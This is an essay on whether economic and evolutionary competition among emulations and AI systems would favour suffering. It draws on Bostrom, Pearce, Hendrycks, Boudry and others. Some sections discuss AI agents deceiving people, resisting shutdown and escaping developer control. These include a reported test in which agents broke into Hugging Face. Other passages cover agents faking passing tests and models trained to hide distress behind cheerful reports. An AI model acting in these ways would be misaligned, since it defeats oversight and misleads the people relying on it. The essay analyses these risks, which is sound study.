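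Disequilibrium doesn't explain all the apparently useless things people do, because our Stone Age ancestors probably did many of them too. A common explanation is that they are signals. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy peacock can carry, so it is good evidence of his health. A quick joke or a difficult dance may similarly show that someone has a good brain or body. If so, play might survive in a competitive future because it would still impress others, and perhaps consciousness would too.

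Bostrom doubts this for several reasons. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which emulations wouldn't need to do because they would reproduce by copying. They might also have more efficient ways to prove their abilities. Lenders today look at bank statements more than at expensive watches, and an auditor could inspect an emulation's mind directly. Suppose a worker spends 10% of her time writing poetry to show how clever she is, while an audit would take 1%. Switching to audits would raise her time for paid work from 90 hours in every 100 to 99, a gain of 10%.

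Not every signal is worth keeping. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great wealth, and some young men today show their toughness through gang violence. A signal can also depend on suffering, as when someone endures a painful initiation to prove loyalty to a group. Auditing would threaten this kind of signal as much as it would threaten poetry, because nobody would need to hurt a worker to test her loyalty if an inspector could confirm it.

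### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom distinguishes two ways eudaimonic agents could lose. They could run out of resources and die out, as an animal species does when a more efficient one takes its food. Or they could survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking.

Suppose that eudaimonic agents and their competitors start with equal resources, and that the eudaimonic agents' resources grow by 1% a year while their competitors' grow by 2%. After 1,000 years, the eudaimonic agents have about 21,000 times their original resources, but their share of the total has fallen from a half to about one part in 19,000.

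Bostrom thinks the competitors might well take that last part too. Even if they didn't, he would call the outcome a disaster, because they would have used up space, energy and matter that eudaimonic agents could have put to better use. But the loss depends on what would have happened without the competitors. He points out that unconscious robots could increase total resources enough to leave eudaimonic agents better off, even with a smaller share.

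The abolitionist project could succeed even if competition eliminated enjoyment or consciousness. If every eudaimonic agent had a hedonic floor, even the last of them, unable to pay for hardware, would never feel worse than neutral. Without the floor, they might suffer terribly as they died out. Eudaimonic agents can still suffer, just as a person who loves music and friendship can get toothache.

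### How drudgery would feel

Drudgery would mean misery only under further assumptions. The workers have to be conscious, and their work has to feel worse than neutral. The bad feeling also has to either make them more productive or be hard to get rid of.

Bostrom's own argument about disequilibrium suggests that the workers might come to enjoy the work. If people would eventually evolve a direct desire for descendants, workers might evolve a direct desire to improve the eighth decimal. Even if they didn't, boredom would be of little use to them. On the theory discussed earlier, mental effort feels unpleasant because concentrating on one task means neglecting others, but these workers have no better task to neglect. If boredom wasted even a little of their time, workers who never felt it would leave more copies and eventually replace the rest.

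People who find such a life repulsive might be judging it too quickly. In *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson advises considering the residents' point of view first. That is reasonable for workers who love what they do, but it doesn't apply to the mindless outsourcers, because they have no point of view.

The workers might also feel nothing. Ng suggested that feelings are worth the resources they use in animals that face too many different situations to inherit a response to each. But if the drudgery hardly varies, a fixed routine may do it just as well with fewer resources. Competition would then push the second scenario towards the first.

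Hatred of the work seems the least likely result of drudgery alone, since a worker who hates the work has a reason to stop. It could still persist if discontent improved the results. A worker who couldn't bear to leave an error in the ninth decimal place might produce better figures than a contented one. Misery might also last only until engineers learned to remove it. Within about a year, emulations might multiply until they earned barely enough to cover their running costs, while engineers might need decades to learn how to remove the strain of constant work from a simulated human brain. Billions of workers could suffer in the meantime, even if selection eventually favoured contentment.

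### The limits that protect human nature

Competition might remove more than enjoyable work and play. In his 2012 essay *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala argues that humans occupy a small region in the space of possible minds, and that various limits keep us there. We can't merge our minds, rewrite our desires, copy our best workers or hand all our thinking to machines. If technology removes these limits, he expects competitors to leave that region and outcompete those who stay.

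He compares this to a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to infect cells or build a protective coat, so shorter strands that copied themselves faster took over. By the 74th transfer, it had lost more than four-fifths of its length. Fish that live in dark caves lose their eyes for a similar reason.

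Spiegelman's experiment shows how fast selection can remove what has become useless, but an economy would remove less. His RNA was given its raw materials, whereas an agent that has to earn a living needs to notice things, plan and deal with others, and it will keep whatever helps it do so. A commenter on the essay also objected that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction. Bostrom would presumably reply that this trend may not continue.

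Sotala's broader claim is more convincing, because human nature has many parts and competition could remove any of them. If ten features each have an independent 90% chance of remaining useful, there is only about a 35% chance that all ten survive. But suffering is one of those features too, and the list of human universals that Sotala quotes includes childhood fears, envy and mourning as well as music and jokes. If minds become very different from ours, we should be less confident that they will have anything like our pain or our joy. They might have new kinds of suffering instead, but Sotala's argument gives no particular reason to expect them.

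Sotala's list of limits includes our inability to change what we desire and how we feel, which is the limit Pearce most wants to remove. Sotala fears that people would make themselves happier in small steps until they were perfectly satisfied and did almost nothing. Competition would work against people who went that far, though not necessarily against those who kept Pearce's gradients. Sotala doubts that anyone will manage to control these pressures, and he expects humanity to vanish.

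### If digital computers can't have minds

Bostrom thinks it makes no basic moral difference whether a mind runs on nerve cells or silicon. Pearce thinks that silicon chips of the present kind can't run a mind at all. He explained why to Vinding (2021), in *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A person experiences many things together. Someone at a football match sees the players all at once, on a single pitch. Philosophers call this binding.
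2. Experience is nothing over and above the physical world, so a unified experience must be a unified physical state.
3. A classical computer, meaning any ordinary digital one, works by keeping its bits separate, each with a definite value of 0 or 1.
4. Therefore a classical computer can't be a single subject of experience, however fast or complex it is.

Pearce thinks this holds even if every bit has a tiny experience of its own, because running a program wouldn't merge those experiences. In *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (Raal, 2025), he compares this to the United States. 330 million Americans communicate with one another, but almost nobody thinks the country itself is conscious.

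Nerve cells also seem to be separate objects that exchange signals, so the argument might rule out human minds too. Pearce answers that the brain binds experience through quantum superpositions, which count in physics as single states. The usual objection is that superpositions in a warm, wet brain last less than a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). Our perception runs about 150 milliseconds behind events, which is at least 150 trillion times longer. Pearce accepts that the superpositions are this brief, but predicts that sufficiently sensitive instruments would find them organised like our experience, where most scientists would expect random noise.

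A functionalist would reject the second step. On that view, the football match is a single experience because information about all the players is available together for memory, speech and action, and a computer could make information available in the same way. Vinding replies that functionalists must then accept that lighthouses hundreds of kilometres apart could form one mind if they exchanged the right signals. He also notes that several other theories of consciousness imply that present computers lack minds, so someone can doubt that computers have minds without accepting the quantum part. Pearce calls his underlying view a conjecture, and told Raal that the abolitionist project would look very different if he were wrong.

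If Pearce is right, digital competitors can't suffer, but they could still take over the work, the hardware and the land. Pearce doesn't draw this conclusion. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), he expected digital computers to augment biological minds, not supplant them. He argued that a machine without experience can't understand experience, so its intelligence would always be incomplete. He also thinks binding is extremely useful. People with one rare disorder can see only one object at a time, and people with another see a moving lion in one place and then in the next, but never see it move.

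These limits on unconscious machines do little to protect conscious minds. A company can outbid conscious workers for hardware without understanding joy, and a machine that lacks binding may find another way to track a lion. Pearce (2026) is very cautious about setting limits on what unconscious machines can do, and points out that the chess program Stockfish beats every human player. Conscious minds would keep a place in the economy only if there were enough paid work that they could do more cheaply than unconscious machines.

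If such work exists, it could bring suffering back by a different route. Vinding asked whether pain might prove useful again in future evolution. Pearce saw no more reason to expect pleasure and pain in nonbiological quantum computers than to expect the taste of garlic. But he said that some artificial networks of living nerve cells could suffer. If binding were valuable and only nerve cells could provide it cheaply, companies would have a reason to grow such networks.

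### Is a world without feeling a success?

People can agree about all of these outcomes and still disagree about how bad they are.

| Who does the work | If only suffering matters | If joy matters too |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious machines | As good as paradise | Almost everything of value is lost |
| Conscious workers who feel neutral | As good as paradise | Almost as bad as having no one |
| Workers who love drudgery | As good as paradise | Good, though narrower than it could be |
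| Workers who hate drudgery | Terrible | Terrible |

The table describes how the workers feel once competition has settled down. Someone concerned only with suffering would also care how the losers died out and whether any animals or people without a floor survived.

Pearce calls himself a negative utilitarian, so he gives priority to reducing suffering. He told Raal that he would press a hypothetical switch that ended all suffering by ending all life, although he wants the law to protect life. But when Raal said that he would choose a universe converted into pure bliss over one with no life, Pearce agreed. If suffering were all that mattered, the two worlds would be equally good, so Pearce seems to value joy at least as a tie-breaker. He would then have some reason to regret a world of unconscious machines, even though it would contain no suffering.

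Someone who cares only about suffering also has to consider the chance that the machines are conscious. Suppose there are ten billion people and 1,000 digital workers for each of them. If there is a 1% chance that these workers are conscious and miserable, the expected number of sufferers is 100 billion, ten times the human population. At a 0.1% chance, it is still ten billion.

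## Does competition among AI systems favour anything like suffering?

Selection among digital workers can happen before emulations exist. Companies already run huge numbers of copies of some AI systems and retire others. This competition clearly rewards systems that seem helpful and content, but there is much less evidence that it rewards anything resembling pain or fear.

If Pearce is right that digital computers can't have experiences, these systems can't suffer, whatever competition does to them. Most of the research leaves that question open and focuses on function, for example whether a system has a state that affects its behaviour the way distress affects an animal's. A system could have such a state without feeling anything.

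### Selfish machines

Hendrycks describes two ways AI might develop. In one, a careful laboratory invents human-level AI and sells it to everyone at a reasonable price, so its trustworthy researchers determine what nearly all such systems are like. He considers this highly improbable. In the other, many companies adapt AI agents to their own purposes. Some tell their agents never to break the law, and others tell them only to avoid getting caught.

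Suppose either kind of agent earns 100 on an ordinary task, and one task in 20 offers an illegal shortcut worth an extra 40 that nobody would detect. The agent with the weaker rule takes the shortcut and averages 102, while the other averages 100. A company that copies whichever agent earns the most will copy the first one, even if nobody there wanted a lawbreaker. For similar reasons, Hendrycks expects competition to favour agents that deceive people, gain power and resist shutdown. This could happen quickly, because AIs could go through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime.

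Fear and pain help animals protect themselves. A mouse survives partly because cats frighten it. But an AI agent could resist shutdown just because it had worked out that its plan would fail if it stopped running, much as a chess program protects its king without fearing checkmate. So even if AI agents become selfish, suffering would follow only if something like fear protected them better than planning did.

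### Domesticated machines

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't specify who or what determines which variants spread. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that this is crucial to which traits evolve. Dogs meet the conditions, since they vary, resemble their parents and have different numbers of puppies. Yet most dogs are friendly, because breeders choose friendly parents and owners often put down a dog that attacks someone.

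Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. AI systems are domesticated by this test, because developers decide which models to train, release and retire. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with rival models and copying itself with small changes.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the standard case, small random changes pass from parents to offspring, and nobody plans the result. AI engineers, however, make large, deliberate changes, and companies borrow one another's ideas, so lines of descent mix. The traits of AI systems therefore don't have to resemble those that blind selection gave to animals.

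Hendrycks thinks competition will force companies to accept selfish systems anyway. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, a blog post about the paper, replies that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because passengers want safety. Customers also want AI systems that do what they ask. This is a reasonable answer for harms that customers notice. But a distressed AI system might still answer customers' questions well, and they would have no selfish reason to care about its distress.

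Farm animals show that selective breeding doesn't reliably remove suffering. Boudry notes that cattle, sheep and pigs still kick and bleat when distressed, after thousands of years of domestication. He takes this to show that self-preservation is hard to breed out. These reactions also show that breeders will tolerate distress that doesn't reduce the yield of meat or milk. Breeders can also increase suffering by accident. Meat chickens, for example, often go lame because breeders have selected them for rapid growth.

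Boudry and Friederich warn that a domesticated AI system can still be dangerous, for instance if an army selects it for its ability to kill. By the same reasoning, it could be miserable if misery were useful to its owner or expensive to remove. Unlike farm animals, AI systems have no wild ancestors whose fears a breeder would have to remove. However, language models learn from human writing, which is full of fear and misery, and they may pick up something similar.

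### Escaping human control

AI systems that people didn't control might evolve more like wild animals. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people define success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human direction.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses Tierra as one example of an ecosystem. In this simulation, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites. Few people would suppose that these programs suffered, so blind selection can apparently produce selfish behaviour without producing anything like pain.

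Müller and colleagues think some current methods are getting closer to an ecosystem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, a language model rewrites the code of an AI agent, the new version takes a set of tests, and successful versions become the parents of later ones. Boudry answers that people wrote the tests and so still decide which agents reproduce. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise assumes that people will at first choose which families of AI systems get computing resources, even when the systems design their own successors.

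Keeping this control may be hard. Müller and his co-authors warn in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for systems that escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose developers delete 99% of a system's unauthorised copies in each round, and each survivor then multiplies into 100, so the total stays constant. If one copy in 10,000 belongs to a variant that survives 2% of the time instead of 1%, the variant doubles every round and outnumbers the original after 14 rounds.

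Something like fear might help AI systems evade deletion, as fear helps animals evade predators, but evasion doesn't require fear. Some computer viruses, which there is no reason to think feel fear, rewrite their own code to hide from antivirus software.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. A commenter on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* argues that the attack erased the boundary between domesticated and feral systems. It does show that agents can escape the limits their developers set. But to evolve like wild animals, they would also have to keep making copies that people failed to delete, and the copies would have to differ in ways that affected their survival. METR thought the agents were mainly trying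 to find out how the test was scored, which is closer to cheating than to establishing a population that evolves on its own.

### What a reward does in training

Most of the selection that shapes today's AI systems happens during training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent as the most obvious selection pressure on the most powerful systems. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small changes to a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its score. This is selection only in a loose sense, because answers that score badly become less likely but no model dies or reproduces.

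If a low reward felt bad, competition to train better models might involve a great deal of suffering. But the way many developers use rewards makes this hard to believe. In group-relative reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward $r_i$. The training program then subtracts the group's average reward $\bar r$:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

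The program makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. For groups of four answers, this gives:

| Rewards | Average | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 |
| 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5.5 | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 |
| −9, −9, −8, −8 | −8.5 | −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 |
| −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the top three rows, the program makes the same changes to the model. In the bottom row, every answer gets a negative reward and the model doesn't change. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so rewards of 0, 0, 10, 10 have the same effect as 0, 0, 1, 1.

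Earlier examples showed that adding a constant to every reward often leaves the best policy unchanged. Here it also leaves every step of training unchanged, so the sign of a reward doesn't measure valence. If negative rewards were painful, a programmer could remove the pain by adding 10 to every reward, even though the resulting model would have exactly the same parameters.

Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't give a better measure of suffering. Whenever the answers in a group get different rewards, some end up with negative numbers, however high the rewards are. Daswani and Leike's theory identifies happiness with doing better than the agent itself expects, whereas the training program calculates this average. Even if the average counted as an expectation, and falling short of it as disappointment, every model would come out exactly as happy as it was unhappy, because the positive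 and negative numbers always cancel out.

A rat punished with a shock feels it and learns from it, but a language model may never process its reward as an input. In the usual set-up, a program scores the model's answer after the model has finished it, and training uses the score only to calculate how to change the parameters.

### Learning only from wrong answers

Competition gives developers a reason to train models on their failures. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model learns only from its failures. They trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 maths problems. The models wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program scored each right answer +1 and each wrong one −1. One version of each model learned only from its right answers, another only from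 its wrong answers, and others from both.

The researchers measured how often a model solved a problem at least once in $k$ tries. The number of tries can change which model does better, because models can fail in different ways. Suppose one model always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every problem. The first does better with one try, but with eight tries it still solves 60%, while the second solves 99.6%.

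Learning only from wrong answers made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better on the first try, and it did at least about as well as the original model even with 256 tries. Learning only from right answers also improved its first try, but made it more confident in a narrower range of answers, and with more than eight tries it did worse than the original model.

Qwen3-4B can reason at length before it answers, but the researchers trained it with that mode switched off. After learning only from wrong answers, it solved 94.0% of test problems with one try and 98.0% with 64. The original model scored about the same with long reasoning switched on (94.5% and 97.8%). Learning only from right answers didn't improve the model.

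Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by how each method changes the model's choice of the next word or symbol. Suppose a model gives a probability of 50% to a wrong step, 30% to a right one, and 20% to another right one. If it picks the wrong step and the program penalises it, a single large update might lower that step to 41% and raise the two good steps to 36% and 23%. If the model instead picks the 30% step and the program rewards it, the other good step loses probability along with the wrong one.

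The two versions had the same goal, so the result doesn't show that punishment works better than reward. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers correctly, learning from right answers is meant to maximise $p$, and learning from wrong answers is meant to minimise $1-p$. A model that learned from every possible answer would change in the same way under either version. These models saw only eight answers per problem, so the versions differed in how they learned from a small sample.

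A programmer could also get the same result without writing a negative reward, by giving 6 for a right answer and 5 for a wrong one and having the program subtract 6 from both. The benefit seems to come from information about mistakes, as in the human experiments where people learned from the word "wrong", and doesn't show that anything unpleasant is needed.

The method shifts probability towards answers the model was already fairly likely to give, so it improves existing knowledge more than it teaches new behaviour. Both models tested were small, and the tests used maths problems, whose answers a program can check. Zhu and colleagues got their best overall results from a method that used both right and wrong answers but gave more weight to the wrong ones. If this works for larger models, competing developers will probably use more negative feedback, which would be worrying only if the feedback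 were unpleasant for the model.

### Threats and tips

Users can also try to motivate a model after training. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that models tend to do better if people threaten them. If that were true, companies would have a commercial reason to threaten their AI systems routinely.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, found no reliable benefit from threatening AI models or offering to pay them. They gave five models 198 very hard science questions and 100 engineering questions, and asked each question 25 times with each of nine prompts. One prompt was neutral. The others included threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy, and offers of a thousand or a trillion dollars.

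On the science questions, only 5 of the 40 comparisons with the neutral prompt were statistically significant, and two would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. On the engineering questions, 10 were significant, but in some of these the prompt lowered the score. One prompt was a fake email saying that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. Both Gemini models did much worse on the engineering questions with this prompt, apparently because they responded to the email instead of the question. The only notable improvement came from a prompt about a mother with cancer and a billion-dollar payment, which raised one model's score by nearly 10 percentage points.

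Scores on individual questions rose by up to 36 points or fell by up to 35. Some of this may be luck. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of 25 tries with the same prompt will differ by 28 points or more roughly one time in 15. Even if the swings are real, a company couldn't easily profit from them, because Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions a threat would help with.

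This is good evidence that threats were a poor way to get better exam answers from those models, all of which are now old. It is weaker evidence about the effects of distress. The threats may have failed because they produced nothing like fear, in which case the experiment doesn't show whether fear would have helped. An exam question also takes much less persistence than a task that lasts for days, where determination or dread might have more effect.

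### States that resemble emotions

Researchers can look for emotion-like states directly inside a model. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) examines a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's researchers found 171 patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. These patterns tracked how positive or negative the conversation was and influenced what the model wrote. Anthropic calls them "functional emotions" and doesn't claim that Claude feels them.

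A model could have such patterns just because it learned to predict human writing. To continue a story about a frightened sailor, it has to represent his fear, but like a novelist, it doesn't have to feel it. Boudry explains much apparently wicked behaviour by language models this way. A model continuing a story about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would say, and a model continuing a romance writes declarations of love.

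*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* gives two reasons to doubt that Claude's emotion-related patterns are comparable to human emotions. The first is that Claude's patterns are consistent and distinct from one another, whereas the brain activity that accompanies a human emotion varies a lot. The second is that human emotions reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while Claude's patterns influence its output without doing this.

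A digital mind could work more regularly than a brain, so the doubt about consistency is not a strong reason to deny that Claude has emotions. The other doubt matters more to whether competition would favour suffering. Pain is useful to animals because it interrupts what they are doing and changes their priorities. A pattern that only affects what a model writes does little of either, so competition would be less likely to preserve it.

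Even so, a distress-like state could spread because it improved a model's test scores. Suppose a calm programming agent solves 50 of 100 tasks and admits that it failed the rest. A desperate one solves only 48, but for another 10 it writes code that passes the automatic tests without doing the job. A developer who relies on those tests scores the calm agent at 50 and the desperate one at 58. If people check the code and count each fake as minus one point, the desperate agent scores 38. Desperation makes the agent worse at its job, so competition would favour it only among developers who check badly.

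Researchers could test which real tasks are like this by strengthening or weakening a model's pattern for desperation and measuring how often it succeeds honestly and how often it cheats. If calm models succeeded honestly more often and cheated less, competition would favour calm models wherever customers could tell the difference. These measurements would not establish whether the desperate model felt anything.

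### Seeming content

Customers mostly see what a system writes, which may be a poor guide to its internal states. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selecting AI systems for usefulness makes them submissive and sycophantic, meaning that they please users even when they shouldn't. It mainly warns that they will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and unhealthy emotions. But a system that tells people what they want to hear may also say that it enjoys its work.

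Hendrycks suggests that many AI systems will acquire two separate traits, being useful and only appearing useful, because either can get a product adopted. The same distinction applies to contentment. If customers dislike an assistant that complains, developers can make it happier or train it to stop complaining. The second is likely to be much easier, because developers can observe complaints but may have no reliable way to measure happiness.

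Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected to Boudry that people will have to judge complex AI systems by outward traits alone. Boudry grants that this is probably true, but points out that dog breeders, who knew nothing about genes, also had to judge by outward traits. Dog breeders had better evidence about feelings, though, because a dog's whimper evolved along with its pain, while an AI system can be trained to say reassuring things about its moods.

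Suppose a model is equally likely to have distress-like states or to lack them. Before training on how to talk about itself, it would report being content 90% of the time if it lacked them and 20% of the time if it had them. A report of contentment would then raise the probability that it lacked them from 50% to 82%. After training, it would report being content 99% of the time in either case, so the same report would leave the probability at 50%.

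Boudry mentions an animal in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* that was bred to want to be eaten and recommends parts of its own body to diners. Boudry suggests that developers might aim for a similar submissiveness, so that AI systems never resist shutdown. Adams's readers know that the animal means what it says. But breeders who selected animals for how convincingly they asked to be eaten might produce one that asked convincingly while being terrified of slaughter.

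Competition might remove hidden distress if the distress and its concealment made a system more expensive to run. If together they used 1% of the system's computing power, for example, a system without either would be cheaper. If they used none, competition would not select against them. The worst case is distress that makes a system more productive while its cheerful replies keep customers happy, because competition would then favour both the distress and its concealment.

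Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI system might understand how people were selecting it and hide its selfishness. They answer that it would already have to be selfish to want to do so. Distress could be concealed without any such motive, because training can produce cheerful answers simply by rewarding them.

Some customers may prefer a system that seems unhappy. Müller and colleagues point out, in an objection Boudry quotes, that even if developers select for docility, the platforms that use their models may select for engagement. A companion app might keep users talking longer if its character sounds hurt when they say goodbye. Competing apps would then copy the hurt tone, and a sad message from such a character would be as unreliable a sign of how the system feels as a cheerful one from an office assistant.

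## Would selection keep working on agents that copy themselves exactly and plan ahead?

Software agents differ from animals in two ways that could weaken selection. A computer can copy a file without errors, so a population of digital minds might never produce the mutations that selection works on. And an agent that plans far ahead can compete effectively even if its desires have nothing to do with winning. If either difference stopped selection from acting on mood, a population that never suffered could stay that way despite competition.

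### Sorting without mutation

The Price equation, used earlier for the share of time agents spend suffering, applies equally well to mood on Pearce's scale for present-day humans. *Price's equation made clear* calls its first term selection and its second transmission. *The Price Equation Program* shows that if every copy has exactly the mood of its original, the transmission term is zero. The change in average mood then equals the selection term, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)/\bar w$, which is the covariance of fitness and mood divided by average fitness.

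*Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* defines fitness as births minus deaths plus one, so an agent that survives counts as one of its own descendants. An agent that makes no copies but avoids deletion has a fitness of 1. A type of agent can therefore grow by 2% a cycle by making 2 copies per 100 agents and losing none, or by making 12 and losing 10.

Suppose three types of agent are equally common at the start. Their moods are +5, +2 and −1, and they grow by 0%, 1% and 2% a cycle. In the first cycle, the average fitness is 1.01 and the covariance is −0.02, so the average mood falls by about 0.02. The population then changes as follows:

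| Cycle | Share at +5 | Share at +2 | Share at −1 | Average mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | +2.00 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 24.7% | 66.2% | +0.29 |
| 200 | 1.6% | 12.0% | 86.3% | −0.54 |
| 500 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 99.3% | −0.98 |

The average has fallen because the happier types have become a tiny minority, not because any agent's mood changed or any agent mutated. By cycle 500, hardly any variation is left, so the average falls by only about 0.0002 a cycle.

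Exact copying preserves any hedonic floor that all agents share at the start, because selection can only change how common the existing types are. The average can therefore never fall below −1, the level of the unhappiest type. If that type had been at 0, no agent would ever have suffered, however long the competition lasted.

If we swap the growth rates, so that the happiest type grows by 2% and the gloomiest by 0%, the average rises to +4.98. If all three types grow at the same rate, it stays at +2. The result therefore depends on how mood and growth are related, which can change over time. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out that the Price equation doesn't predict even the next generation, because the covariance may be different by then. The table can run to cycle 500 only because the example keeps the growth rates fixed. If cheerful workers earned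 more once they were rare, they might never disappear.

### Encrypted replicators

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the common view that selection will continue for as long as there is competition. He was answering Perry Metzger, who had said that limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics are enough for selection pressure. Yudkowsky asks how much pressure these conditions produce.

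Corporations compete for limited resources, sometimes go bankrupt, and occasionally spin off new companies. But a corporation's character depends a lot on its senior managers, who can't be copied into the new company. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can't build on more than about four generations of success. By contrast, only about one letter in 100 million of DNA changes per generation. A gene that gives a 3% advantage therefore has time to spread through a population over hundreds of generations, and another gene that depends on it can then spread too.

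Tiny self-copying machines could copy themselves even more accurately than DNA does, and Yudkowsky argues that this would keep them from evolving much. Engineers could encrypt each machine's instructions so that changing a single bit scrambled all of them. A machine with a copying error would then almost certainly fail. The working machines would be nearly identical, so they would reproduce at nearly the same rate, and the covariance in the Price equation would be tiny.

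Some errors might still get through, such as a badly assembled robot arm that assembles other arms badly in the same way. Yudkowsky imagines an error that happens to help, letting a machine copy itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. If one machine in a million had this fault, the faulty type would need about two billion doublings to make up half the population. But if the visible universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms, the machines would run out of atoms after at most 266 doublings, even if each copy needed only one. Any further selection would require old machines to die and make room for new ones.

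Yudkowsky concludes that selection produces complex adaptations only under demanding conditions. The things that replicate must vary a lot in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce, and these two kinds of variation must stay correlated. Descendants must closely resemble distant ancestors, and newcomers must keep replacing a large part of the population for many generations.

An economy of emulations that last an hour would easily meet the condition about replacement. It might also meet the other conditions at first, if investors had scanned many different people. Exact copying would stop new kinds of emulation from appearing by accident, but it would preserve the differences between existing ones, including in mood.

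A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made another good objection, that selection can do great harm without building anything complex. For example, machines might copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If the circuit fails in one machine and the machine's copies inherit the fault, its descendants will multiply without limit.

Suffering could return by a similarly short route if engineers had created the hedonic floor by switching off the brain circuits for pain, because one change might switch them on again. Removing the circuits would be safer, because selection would then have to rebuild them through a long series of changes, each of which would have to be useful, or at least harmless, on its own. Exact copying would make such a series extremely unlikely.

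### The same file can become a different agent

Bostrom agrees that advanced agents could make copying errors negligible. Before running a copied emulation, an operator could check several times that it was identical to the original. Suppose one copy in 1,000 has an error, and each of three independent checks misses one error in a million. Then only one copy in $10^{21}$ has an undetected error. If a trillion agents each made one copy a day, an undetected error would occur about once in 2.7 million years. A fault that affected all three checks would make undetected errors more common.

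But Bostrom thinks new variants would appear anyway, because agents change after copying. They learn, mature, acquire new abilities and pick up ideas from one another. They might also exchange parts of their minds, and the combinations could behave unexpectedly. If emulations consist of ten modules and each module comes in 20 versions, engineers can test all 200 versions separately but not all 10 trillion combinations.

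Whether learning affects later generations depends on which version of an agent the operator copies. Suppose a worker without a floor starts at +5 but becomes warier with every cycle of work, so that her mood falls by 0.01 each time. If the operator always copies her current version, she and her copies will reach 0 after 500 cycles and −1 after 600. This could happen even if gloomy workers had no advantage, in which case the selection term in the Price equation would be zero and the transmission term would be −0.01 per cycle. If the operator made every copy from the original file, each would start at +5 but lack everything the worker had learned since. Competition would favour copying the experienced worker if her experience was worth more to the operator than the original's better mood.

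As a defence, Bostrom suggests that an emulation could copy herself before making a change and give the copy the power to reverse it, within some period, if the copy judged that the change had been for the worse. This might work well for an emulation who wanted to keep her floor, but it wouldn't help if she wanted to lose it or if the changes were so gradual that each one seemed acceptable.

He doubts that a society could prevent every dangerous variant without banning experiments, enhancement and social change, and he thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself. Even these bans would not be enough if the original population already contained dangerous variants. He argues that some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to compete better, and exact copying would preserve those traits.

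### Patient agents

Even a varied population might keep its values if its members planned far enough ahead. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that both have reason to do the same things for a long time. Each has to survive, gather resources and defend itself, or the other will take everything. The one that wants happy people can create them later. If both compete equally well, selection won't favour either set of values.

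Christiano thinks selection would instead favour patience. Suppose two agents start with equal fortunes and earn 5% a year, but one spends 4% of its fortune every year and the other spends 1%. After 200 years, the patient agent is about 350 times as rich as the other, whatever it eventually intends to buy.

He argues that nature doesn't work this way, because animals don't reason backwards from distant goals. An animal that didn't want food or sex wouldn't pursue them as a means to something else. People do plan, but they can't pass on their plans reliably, because their children have their own ideas. Foundations have a similar problem, because their values drift towards those of the people they can hire. Machines that planned well and could choose their successors' values would face neither obstacle.

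This is a good argument that values needn't become more selfish under competition. It is much less reassuring about suffering, because an agent's values differ from how it and its workers feel. Suppose a patient agent wants a happy universe in the end, but frightened workers build 1% more per cycle than contented ones. If it insists on contented workers and its rival doesn't, and both reinvest everything they produce, the rival will be about 145 times as rich after 500 cycles. The agent could keep up by frightening its own workers and promising itself to stop later.

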